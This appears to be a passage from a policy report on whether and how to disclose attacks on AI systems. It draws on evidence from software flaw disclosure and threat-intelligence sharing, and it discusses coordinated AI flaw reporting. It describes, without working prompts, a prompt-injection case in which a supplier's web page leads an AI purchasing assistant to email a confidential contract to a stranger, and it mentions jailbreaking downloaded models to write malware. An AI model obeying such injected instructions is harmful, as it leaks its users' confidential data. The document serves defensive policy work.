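Whether publication helps also depends on how quickly companies make repairs. If every company repairs six months after publication, and attacks arrive evenly over the year, each company bears half of the 7% and half of the 1%, which adds up to 4%, the same as before publication. If most attacks come in the first few weeks, repairing after six months leaves companies worse off than before publication.

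Someone who finds an attack can also warn companies privately, instead of publishing it or staying silent. Suppose a private warning would not leak and would get 20% of the companies to repair their systems. The average risk would fall to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%. Open release would do better only if it got more than 60% to repair. Since 20% would have repaired after a private warning, more than half of the other 80% would have to repair too.

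If the warning leaks and nobody else repairs, the risk becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 7% = 5.8%. Private sharing is therefore better than silence only if the chance of a leak is below 25%. A leak matters less when the private warning protects more companies. Once the warning gets half of them to repair, the group is no worse off than under silence, even if a leak is certain.

Nobody has measured these quantities for attacks on AI systems, but there is more than twenty years of data on software.

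### What happened when software flaws became public

One argument for disclosure is that it embarrasses vendors into fixing flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT, the US center for reporting flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor with an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones.

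The finding depends on statistical adjustment. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the raw data and found the opposite, with publicly disclosed flaws going unpatched for longer. A likely reason is that people report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those. The post then fitted its own model and concluded that private disclosure lengthened the wait by about 35%. But the model fits poorly, and its coefficient for private disclosure is positive on average. In this type of model, that ordinarily means faster patching, so the conclusion may be backwards. Public pressure probably makes vendors patch faster, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

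Attackers also respond to publication. Between November 2002 and December 2003, 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, watched for attempts to exploit 328 known flaws and recorded attempts on only 44. A newly published flaw drew 0.74 more attempts per computer per day than one that was still secret, or about 0.11 more after adjustment for differences between flaws. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. Attackers seem to have studied the patch to learn what it repaired. Honeypots count attempts, so these figures don't measure how many real companies suffered a breach.

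Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million real computers between 2008 and 2011. They started with flaws that were public by then, identified the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched old download records for when those files first appeared. If a file had appeared before the flaw was public, it was a "zero-day" attack. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before they were public, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

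These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and one for two and a half years. So p₀ isn't zero, because attackers may already be using a flaw that defenders have never heard of. But 15 of the 18 had hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras saw between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files per day, and think repackaged copies can't account for all of them.

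This is strong evidence that attackers reuse what becomes public, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The study covers only flaws that somebody was already exploiting and has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so some of the attacks might have spread anyway. The number of malicious files is also weak evidence of how many reached a computer that was still vulnerable.

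### Full and limited disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closest to comparing the two policies that a library must choose between. Under limited disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor or security companies first, while under full disclosure everybody hears at once. Mitra and Ransbotham analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms and linked them to a national database of flaws. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper.

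Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest in LSE Business Review that full disclosure made defenders quicker too, so attackers gave up and moved on. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

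In the calculation, full disclosure makes both attacks and repairs happen sooner. A hospital that takes months to approve a change is worse off, because it faces the earlier attacks without getting the earlier repair. The effect was also larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because security staff were overloaded. A library that released hundreds of new attacks on one day could cause the same problem. However, the comparison is observational, so the flaws that people choose to disclose fully may differ in kind from the others. An alert also shows only that somebody attacked a firm, not that the attack succeeded.

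### Public exploit code

Later research separates announcing a flaw from releasing code that exploits it, which is roughly the difference between a technique entry and a runnable test. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study with the security company Kenna, covers 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organizations. Attackers exploited flaws with public exploit code almost 15 times as much as flaws without it, and across six times as many organizations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the multiple was nearly 30.

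Much of that difference may come from selection, since people write exploit code for the flaws most worth exploiting. The timing data are stronger evidence. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, but organizations didn't fix the flaws any sooner, and detection signatures took longer to appear. An earlier study by the same partners, reported in Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, covered 473 exploited flaws and estimated the attackers' advantage at 47 days. Although the estimates differ widely, both studies found that releasing working code before the patch helped attackers and did not make defenders act faster.

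VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found confirmed attacks for only 1% of software flaws in 2025, despite a large increase in public demonstration code. Such code can be hard to use. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 public examples for *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* and cited the difficulty of reproducing them as one reason research on them has lagged. So p₂ may be barely higher than p₀ for a typical software flaw.

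Attackers also often exploit flaws before they are published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of the year. Attackers had begun exploiting 23.43% of them on or before the day they entered CVE, the public register of software flaws, down from 28.93% in 2025. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, so defenders have less time to respond.

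The share that repairs, f, varies widely. In Cyentia's data, organizations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took more than 900 days to do the same for Linux or SAP. In one measurement of ordinary users' computers, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch by the time an exploit was out. With the invented figures above, 14% would be far below the break-even point, although the share keeps rising after the exploit is out.

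### Which results carry over to AI

The findings about attackers probably carry over to AI attacks, and the delay may be shorter because attackers can use a published prompt unchanged. The findings about defenders are less likely to carry over because they depend on patches. Each row of the table below changes one of the invented starting figures.

| How AI may differ from ordinary software | What changes in the calculation | Share of companies that must repair |
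|---|---|---|
| No difference | Nothing | 50% |
| A repair works only partly | p₁ rises from 1% to 3% | 75% |
| Attackers can use published text at once | p₂ rises from 7% to 10% | 67% |
| Attackers' own AI agents find similar attacks | p₀ rises from 4% to 6% | 17% |
| After a private report, a developer protects 80% of companies | Risk without publication falls from 4% to 1.6% | 90% |

**Partial repairs.** A software patch replaces the faulty code, but training a model against an attack only makes the attack less likely to work, and perhaps only when the wording is similar, as with the repairs that Tensor Trust players made. Some repairs around the model, such as making the user approve every outgoing email, are closer to a true patch. If a repair leaves companies no safer than they were before publication (p₁ ≥ p₀), publication can't help, however many of them make the repair.

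**Downloaded weights.** A developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. A hospital that runs such a model must install a new version or add a filter itself, which makes f lower and slower to rise, much as with Linux in Cyentia's data. The problem is worse when the attacker runs the model. Someone who jailbreaks a private copy to write malware will keep the old version, so repairing the model doesn't protect the malware's victims. This resembles the master-key problem, except that the attacker controls the system that needs the repair. But someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak may add little to what they could already do.

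When an attack transfers to other models, as many did in the spring 2025 competition, f has to include the customers of every affected vendor. If a researcher tells one vendor, waits for its repair and then publishes, the other affected vendors' customers go straight from p₀ to p₂. Many vendors can also depend on a single model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products built on the same technology.

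**Hosted models.** A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer within hours. If the change works, f rises to nearly 100% for those customers, which no software vendor that depends on users to install patches can match. The change also reveals less to attackers, who can take a software patch apart to see what it fixed but can only probe a hosted model from outside.

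This is a better argument for telling the developer first than for publishing, even though repairs would quickly follow publication. As the last row of the table shows, if a private report already protects 80% of companies, publication can help only the other 20%, and more than half of those would have to act on it for publication to do more good than harm. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that public pressure may still be necessary to make the developer act at all. Setting a publication deadline provides some of that pressure without exposing everyone on the first day.

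How much the entry contains may matter more than any of these differences. Defenders can make the most durable repairs from a description of the technique alone, so leaving out the working text should lower p₂ much more than it lowers f. This makes the premise that publication helps defenders more fairly convincing for technique entries. For working text against hosted models, the software evidence favors reporting privately first and publishing after the repair, when the text is still useful for regression tests. For working text that turns downloaded models to harmful uses, waiting achieves little because no repair is coming, and the case for publishing depends almost entirely on whether attackers already have something just as good.

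### Coordinated disclosure for AI

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before publishing its details. Software has had channels for this for decades. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many AI vendors offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Those with a program almost always require a confidentiality agreement, and most of these agreements prevent the researcher from ever telling governments or other developers. Such an agreement protects one vendor's customers but leaves other vendors' customers at p₀ indefinitely.

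In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a system to replace this, in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize it. Many researchers, they write, either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected developers. The proposal has several parts:

- a standard report, which gives the system, the time, the policy violated, steps to reproduce the flaw, and how often the bad output appears
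- a "safe harbor", in which developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules (at present, terms of service may forbid the testing itself)
- rewards for reports of safety problems as well as security ones
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected and set a waiting period before the public hears of it

The center would matter most for attacks that transfer between models, because it would work out whom to tell. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre told Stanford HAI that researchers currently either email the developer about a flaw and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company, and that neither approach ensures a fix.

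FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for ATLAS. Most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, which a developer needs to know to reproduce the problem. Only CERT and Google asked whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, which a recipient needs to know to judge how urgent the repair is.

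The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and MITRE. Reporters wanted a short form but recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI's form requires six fields, offers up to 30, and shows only the relevant ones. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

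FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a report that other programs can read. It uses the affected model's name to suggest recipients, such as the developer, a coordinator like CERT, and incident databases. The reporter decides which to include. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so attackers have no central store of unrepaired flaws to steal.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, which led to clearer wording and other changes to the form. When the demo opened on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file for the reporter to download (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more, so the file alone should save some work. But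 FLARE-AI can't make a recipient read a report or repair anything. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up the response.

Sending a report to more recipients can also increase the chance of a leak. If, for illustration, each of 12 recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. In the earlier example, where a private warning got 20% of companies to make repairs, the warning was worth sending only if the chance of a leak was below 25%. Including a developer that can protect thousands of customers is easily worth another 2% risk. Sending the report to an organization that can't repair anything, and won't warn anyone who can, adds risk without any benefit.

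Public incident databases need particular care. FLARE-AI's preselected list of recipients includes suitable databases as well as the developers, and some of those databases publish the reports they receive. A researcher who accepts the whole list could make an attack public before anyone has fixed the flaw it exploits. The Disclosure Coordination Center would have set a waiting period to prevent this, but FLARE-AI lets the reporter decide who receives the report. A government body might eventually take on some of the center's work. A bill before the US Congress would have NIST develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them.

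## Who contributes: evidence from threat-intelligence sharing

A reporting tool such as FLARE-AI is useful only if people submit reports. The third premise is that defenders left to themselves share too little, as the models of sharing between firms predict. AI attack libraries are too new to provide a good test of this premise, but organizations have shared threat intelligence about ordinary computer attacks for more than twenty years, and auditors and researchers have studied who contributes it.

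### How an indicator travels

Organizations in the same sector often exchange threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), whose staff collect reports and sensor data from members, analyze them, and send out warnings and advice. The Multi-State ISAC, for example, serves US state and local governments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it issues alerts about ransomware, shares the technical traces of break-ins, and recommends defenses. Its data come from about 400,000 devices running security software, nearly 1,100 intrusion detectors, and thousands of users of a service that blocks malicious web addresses. Federal subsidies made membership free for more than two decades, but members now pay fees.

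Much of what such bodies circulate consists of indicators, which are details that help a computer recognize a known attack, such as the address of a malicious server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Suppose an analyst at a hospital finds a malicious server behind a scam email. In the usual process, described in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the analyst records the server's address in STIX, a standard format that programs can read, and uploads the record to a server run by a company or public body. Other organizations' software downloads the record and can add the address to their firewalls' blocklists.

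The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs an exchange of this kind called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Taking part is free and voluntary. Participants sign an agreement and send in indicators over an encrypted connection. CISA removes the sender's name and any personal details unrelated to the threat, then passes the indicators on. One feed goes to federal agencies, another to all participants, and a third to companies that have signed a closer cooperation agreement.

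Companies have less reason to withhold threat indicators, such as lists of criminals' servers, than working attack prompts. Criminals can do little with a list of their own servers, but they can use a prompt immediately. If companies rarely share even indicators, the maintainers of an attack library can't count on them to contribute anything more sensitive.

### Contributors to the government exchange

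Very few participants in AIS contributed anything in its early years. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), 2 of 188 participants sent CISA indicators in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the rest only read them. Few contributed even though the White House had told federal agencies in January 2016 to take an active part.

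Later audits do not repeat that count, but they show that the exchange depended heavily on a few suppliers. These totals, which include some defensive measures as well as indicators, come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
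| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Sharing collapsed in 2022 when one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped contributing. The federal feed shrank from about 9.5 million items to 0.4 million. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the participant had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS.

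The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a security company whose customers contribute data. It joined in March and supplied 89% of that year's public feed. The feed grew almost tenfold from 514,000 items in 2023, but without this company it would have held only about 545,000.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) could not verify the volumes for 2019 and 2020, because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and the documents contradicted one another. Some organizations also receive AIS data through intermediaries, so the program reaches more organizations than the table shows.

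Free-riding is only one possible reason so few contribute. CISA officials told the auditors that some federal bodies did not want to spend staff time preparing internal findings for outsiders. Others would share only with federal agencies, or only within their own sector. Smaller agencies and companies could email a report but lacked the staff to convert it into the required format, which many security products supported poorly. Some organizations said they had nothing to add that others would value.

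CISA also did little to recruit contributors. In 2017 and 2018 it had no staff dedicated to AIS. The program's manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organization learned of AIS only through its own research. Some of the decline may reflect poor management rather than a general problem with sharing.

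Most of the participants' reasons fit the example of the ten firms, where writing an entry is more work than it is worth to the firm that writes it. Such a firm may stay silent because it has too few staff, rather than because it is selfish or secretive. A library can reduce the work by using shorter forms, or by accepting an email and having its own editors write the entry.

A low share of contributors isn't enough to show that defenders share too little, because defenders lose nothing when an organization with nothing new to report doesn't contribute. For example, one security company that monitors thousands of customers might already see everything those customers would have reported. Researchers can judge whether the missing reports matter by checking how much the reports from different sources overlap.

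### What open feeds contain

Jin and colleagues made this comparison for sources that publish data in the STIX format. They began with 84 services, of which 23 were inaccessible, 19 required payment or membership of a closed community, and 32 used the format without publishing data in it. They collected everything the remaining ten published between October 2014 and April 2023, a total of 10.4 million records, of which 6.4 million were distinct.

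A few sources dominated here too. Most of the records were sent over a standard transfer protocol, and two sources supplied 88% of those. One of them, Hail a TAXII, stopped publishing in June 2022. But each source is a platform that may carry findings from many people, so the findings may be less concentrated than the platforms.

Only 4.1% of the data duplicated another source's, while 37.9% repeated something the same source had already published. Jin and colleagues note that earlier studies also found most data in threat feeds to be unique. The small overlap between sources is better evidence for the third premise than the number of contributors, because it suggests that an organization that shares nothing often knows something others don't.

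Low overlap may have other explanations, though. Some records may describe attacks on a single company and be of little use elsewhere. The comparison also relied on exact values, such as a file's fingerprint, so two slightly different copies of the same malicious program would count as separate discoveries. An attack library would have the same problem with two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words.

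The ten sources published an average of 2,063 distinct records a day, which Jin and colleagues consider inadequate. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests security software, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. Many of these are presumably minor variants that defenders wouldn't need separate records for, but the difference is still very large.

Commercial interest probably explains part of the shortage. Jesus, Bains and Chang observe in *Sharing Is Caring* that nearly all feeds come from specialized businesses, which have a commercial reason not to publish their findings in time to stop an attack. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit through which security companies exchange data. He writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025) that the industry has struggled to sustain high-quality sharing on a large scale, especially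 under competitive pressure. AI security vendors have a similar reason not to publish the attacks they find.

### Whether the shared data helped

Some of the open data arrived in time to be useful. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in the feeds no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a popular service for scanning suspicious files and addresses. Records of malicious files arrived much later. Jin and colleagues looked for the first known samples of the Mirai botnet and the WannaCry ransomware, and found them in only two sources. These published Mirai's fingerprint 43 and 55 days after its first detection, and WannaCry's after 96 and 109 days. Later variants took an average of 10 to 50 days, depending on the program and the source. Records this late may be of little use, since one study that Jin and colleagues cite found that 54% of malware samples were active for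 only 24 hours.

A similar delay would make an attack library's warnings much less useful. An entry published three months late would come after the first wave of copied attacks, since Tensor Trust players did most of their copying on the first day.

The records also contained little guidance on what to do. More than 90% of the data consisted of malware signatures and web addresses. Only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that security software could use to detect the attack automatically. More than half of the indicators were written in ordinary prose, which a person would have to read and convert. Nineteen percent of the data naming the attackers was incorrect.

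Users of AIS had similar complaints. The DHS Office of Inspector General questioned 17 of them for its 2020 audit, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background information needed to choose a response. Six had to add information from other sources. Five called the program effective or helpful. Two years later, users reported false alarms, some caused by harmless items in the public feed. CISA has since improved its list of items known to be safe and begun scoring indicators so recipients can filter out doubtful ones.

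For its latest audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Ten replied, all private organizations. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who reply are probably more engaged than those who don't.

These studies describe the quality of the data but don't count the attacks it prevented, so we can't tell from them whether a feed, good or poor, was worth its cost. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but had no detailed account of how it used the money. Without one, CISA couldn't have worked out whether the sharing was worth its cost either.

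The complaints about missing background are probably the most relevant result for an attack library. Users couldn't decide what to do with many of the indicators, even though a blocked address needs little explanation. An attack prompt needs more, such as how it arrived and what stopped it. Contributors who automatically upload everything their filters catch would provide millions of prompts with almost none of this background.

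### A database that makes contributing easy

Social media companies share fingerprints of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). When one member finds a video of an attack, it computes a hash, a number that identifies the video but can't be turned back into it, and adds the hash to a common database. Other members compare new uploads with the database and decide for themselves how to handle matches. Contributing therefore takes little effort, reveals nothing about users and gives terrorists no new material.

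GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 members and lists 23 companies or platforms that had connected to its hash database or were connecting to it. The report gives hash totals but doesn't break them down by contributor, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two large companies supply most of the hashes.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much members have discovered. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes, but these represented only about 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. Almost 120,000 of the hashes carried the label for one killing in Udaipur, India. During the year, the database grew by about 123,500 hashes, yet the number of distinct items stayed almost the same. Members may have added new hashes of items already in the database, or removals may have offset additions. Rewordings of a jailbreak could inflate an attack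 library's total in the same way.

Members contribute hashes more often than they record feedback on them. Any participating member can record whether it agrees with a hash's label and whether the hash belongs in the database, which would help others decide how far to trust it. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had such feedback, the same as a year earlier, when GIFCT (2025) said it was trying to understand what kept members from taking part. Since members make their own decision about each match, they have probably reviewed far more hashes without recording the result. Most existing feedback expresses agreement, so some members may see no point in adding more. But without it, database users can't tell whether several companies have checked a hash or none have.

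### When the main funder leaves

Sharing bodies also need money to pay their staff, and the Multi-State ISAC shows what can happen when a government stops providing it. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that CISA announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and that the center ran on emergency money until the end of September. CISA said it would instead support state and local governments through grants and free services. The center began to rely on membership fees. The lowest was $1,495 a year, for organizations with budgets below $25 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

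On the day the federal money ended, the center had 18,574 members, including every state. Eight months later, it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies with their own membership, and 2,895 whose states had paid for them. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after deciding that membership wasn't worth the money.

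The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, takes a more favorable view. Its *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (2026) presents passing 5,000 members under the new model as an affirmation of the MS-ISAC's value. Its *Standing Strong Together* adds that statewide memberships make more than 25,000 local governments and agencies eligible to join, though Cybersecurity Dive counted far fewer that had joined this way.

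Some members that left may have wanted the service but been unable to pay, since many states had already passed their budgets. Others, like Kentucky, apparently valued it at less than the fee. Free-riding can't explain all the departures, because members that leave lose access to the center's data. The fees also cover monitoring and other services that cost the center more money with each additional user.

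The center's data sources shrank only slightly, although most of its members had left. Its chief executive said the threat information was as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, and the center had only recently begun to disconnect thousands of organizations that had neither paid nor canceled. If he is right, most of the members who left had read the center's information but supplied little. Excluding them saved some staff time and did little damage to the collection, but it left many small governments without the center's warnings.

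An attack library that charged its readers would probably lose the same kind of member. Their departure would save even less money, because letting one more town read a web page costs almost nothing.

In April 2025, the CVE register of software flaws nearly lost its only funder, CISA, which contracts MITRE to run it. MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire and, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), said it would add no new flaws after April 16. MITRE expected a lapse to harm national databases, security products and incident response. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million. CISA later denied any shortage of money and blamed a problem with contract administration.

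The CVE register now looks safer. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and removed its looming expiry date. According to Brumfield's sources, CVE appears to have moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. But according to daily.dev's summary of the article, the contract remains opaque even to CVE's board members. The European Union has also launched its own database of flaws.

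Security companies worldwide build products on CVE, and many could afford to help fund it, but none had much reason to while the US government paid. This fits Varian's result that the party with the most to gain supplies everything, and it left CVE dependent on one agency completing its paperwork. An AI attack library with a single sponsor would run the same risk, whether that sponsor was a government or a large AI developer.

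### What volunteers supply

One objection to the third premise is that AI attack libraries don't seem to lack contributors. ATLAS has grown quickly with help from outside companies, NVIDIA and Microsoft give away the two main testing tools, and hundreds of contestants write new attacks for prizes.

Many people have also volunteered for ordinary security work. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members and was the largest known volunteer community of its kind at the time. Membership is a poor guide to contribution, as AIS shows, and an emergency may attract people who wouldn't volunteer for routine work. Still, so many people probably wouldn't have joined if defenders cared only about their own systems.

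Many contributors to AI attack libraries get something in return. Security vendors get advertising. A large company that helps write ATLAS can influence the terms that customers and regulators will use. Researchers gain publications and a reputation, which can lead to a job.

AIS offers contributors much less recognition, because CISA removes their names and finding a malicious server's address earns little prestige. The low share of AIS participants who contribute therefore probably underestimates how many would contribute to a library that credits discoveries. It may overestimate how many would submit embarrassing reports, which contributors would prefer to make anonymously.

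Credit goes mostly to whoever finds something first, so it gives firms little reason to check existing entries. Suppose that retesting an old entry takes one unit of effort and brings each of ten firms a benefit worth 0.3 units. The total benefit would be 3 units, but a firm that did the work would lose 0.7 on balance, and confirming another company's discovery would bring it little attention. The sparse feedback in GIFCT's database suggests that firms neglect checking even when it takes a few clicks. Likewise, the separate projects whose data went into PICorpus had no reason to remove the duplicates between them.

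Updating has the same problem. Attacks can stop working when developers replace their models, so someone needs to rerun a library's old entries and record the results. The DHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 audit of AIS cited a finding that much of the data came with no explanation of whether an indicator was still relevant. GIFCT's members sometimes remove hashes because they no longer have the original material to check. An attack library could avoid that difficulty by storing each attack's test setup with its text, but someone would still have to run the test.

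Commercial motives may also distort what the library covers. Even if the techniques that Zenity contributed are accurate, vendors have little reason to publicize a weakness that no product can address, or to report that a simple change of settings would prevent an attack.

Companies have the least to gain from reporting their own failures. The ATLAS case studies on Slack's assistant and OpenClaw both began with outside security firms, which could take credit for finding a weakness in someone else's product. If a purchasing assistant emails a confidential contract to a stranger, the company that used it gets no credit for reporting this and may lose customers. According to CISA officials, federal organizations tend to be reluctant to send data on their own incidents through automated connections, even though AIS hides the sender's name. Microsoft did publish a successful attack on an internal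 system in 2020, but its own red team had carried out that attack as an exercise.

Vendors and researchers publish the new techniques they find fairly readily, but retests, corrections and victims' accounts are harder to get. A library with a small budget would probably do more good by hiring an editor to retest old attacks and interview companies after an incident than by offering prizes for new attacks.

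## What makes organizations willing to share and to rely on what is shared

Suppose a supplier's web page got a company's AI purchasing assistant to email a confidential contract to a stranger. Before the company reports this to a shared library, it has to trust that nobody will leak the report, cite it in court or use it to win over the company's customers. A hospital that reads the entry has to trust that it is true and current, and that nobody planted it.

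The fourth premise requires members to contribute to the library and to trust what others contribute, but a measure that encourages one can discourage the other. For example, removing a company's name from its report makes the company safer but gives a hospital less reason to believe the report.

### What a contributor risks

The other party to the contract could sue, and its lawyers could use the report to show that the company knew its assistant was unsafe. A regulator might open an investigation. Customers might leave, and a rival's sales staff could quote the report to them. Contributors that compete with one another also have to worry about antitrust law. Developers who meet to discuss attacks on their models must avoid subjects such as prices, and may want a lawyer in the room.

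The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, so it has an interest in making these claims. But Longpre and Appel point out that outside researchers lack legal protection too.

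Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely, as with FLARE-AI's recipients. If a leak would cost the contributor L, and each of n readers has an independent chance r of causing one, the contributor's expected loss is

L × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

With invented figures of L = 50 and r = 1%, the expected loss is about 4.8 with ten readers and 31.7 with a hundred. Suppose contributing gives the company access to other members' reports, worth 5 to it. It would then report to a group of ten but not to a group of a hundred, even if the hundred readers would gain far more from the report than the company stands to lose.

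### Anonymity, labels and small groups

Removing names reduces L. If the company would lose only 5 when an anonymous report leaks, its expected loss with a hundred readers falls to about 3.2, and it would share the report with all of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the reporter's anonymity as one of seven basic design choices.

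AI incidents are harder to anonymize than a malicious server's address. The log of a hijacked assistant may contain the company's system prompt, the names of its suppliers and part of a contract. Somebody has to remove these without removing the details that explain how the attack worked.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) lets the sender of a report limit how widely it is shared. The sender puts one of five labels on the report, and recipients agree to respect it. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the label definitions.

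| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A company can share one incident in several messages with different Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels. It could give the library's editor the full account under TLP:RED, send the attack text under TLP:AMBER to other firms that use the same AI assistant, and let the library publish a technique entry under TLP:CLEAR. An open library can publish only material that its contributors have cleared for everyone, so it needs staff who can receive the rest in confidence.

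The labels aren't legally binding in themselves. They work best in small groups whose members know one another, because a member who ignores a label risks losing access to the other members' reports. In a group of thousands, it may be impossible to find out who leaked a report.

### The American legal shield

In the United States, the main legal protection for companies that share threat information comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Labels and anonymity give no protection in court. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* describes two more protections: public-records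 requests can't reach the shared information, and companies keep their legal privileges when they share it. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds that the Act restricts how regulators can use what companies share.

The Act protects a company when it shares information about a failure, but doesn't cover the failure itself, so the company whose assistant sent out the contract could still be sued over the contract.

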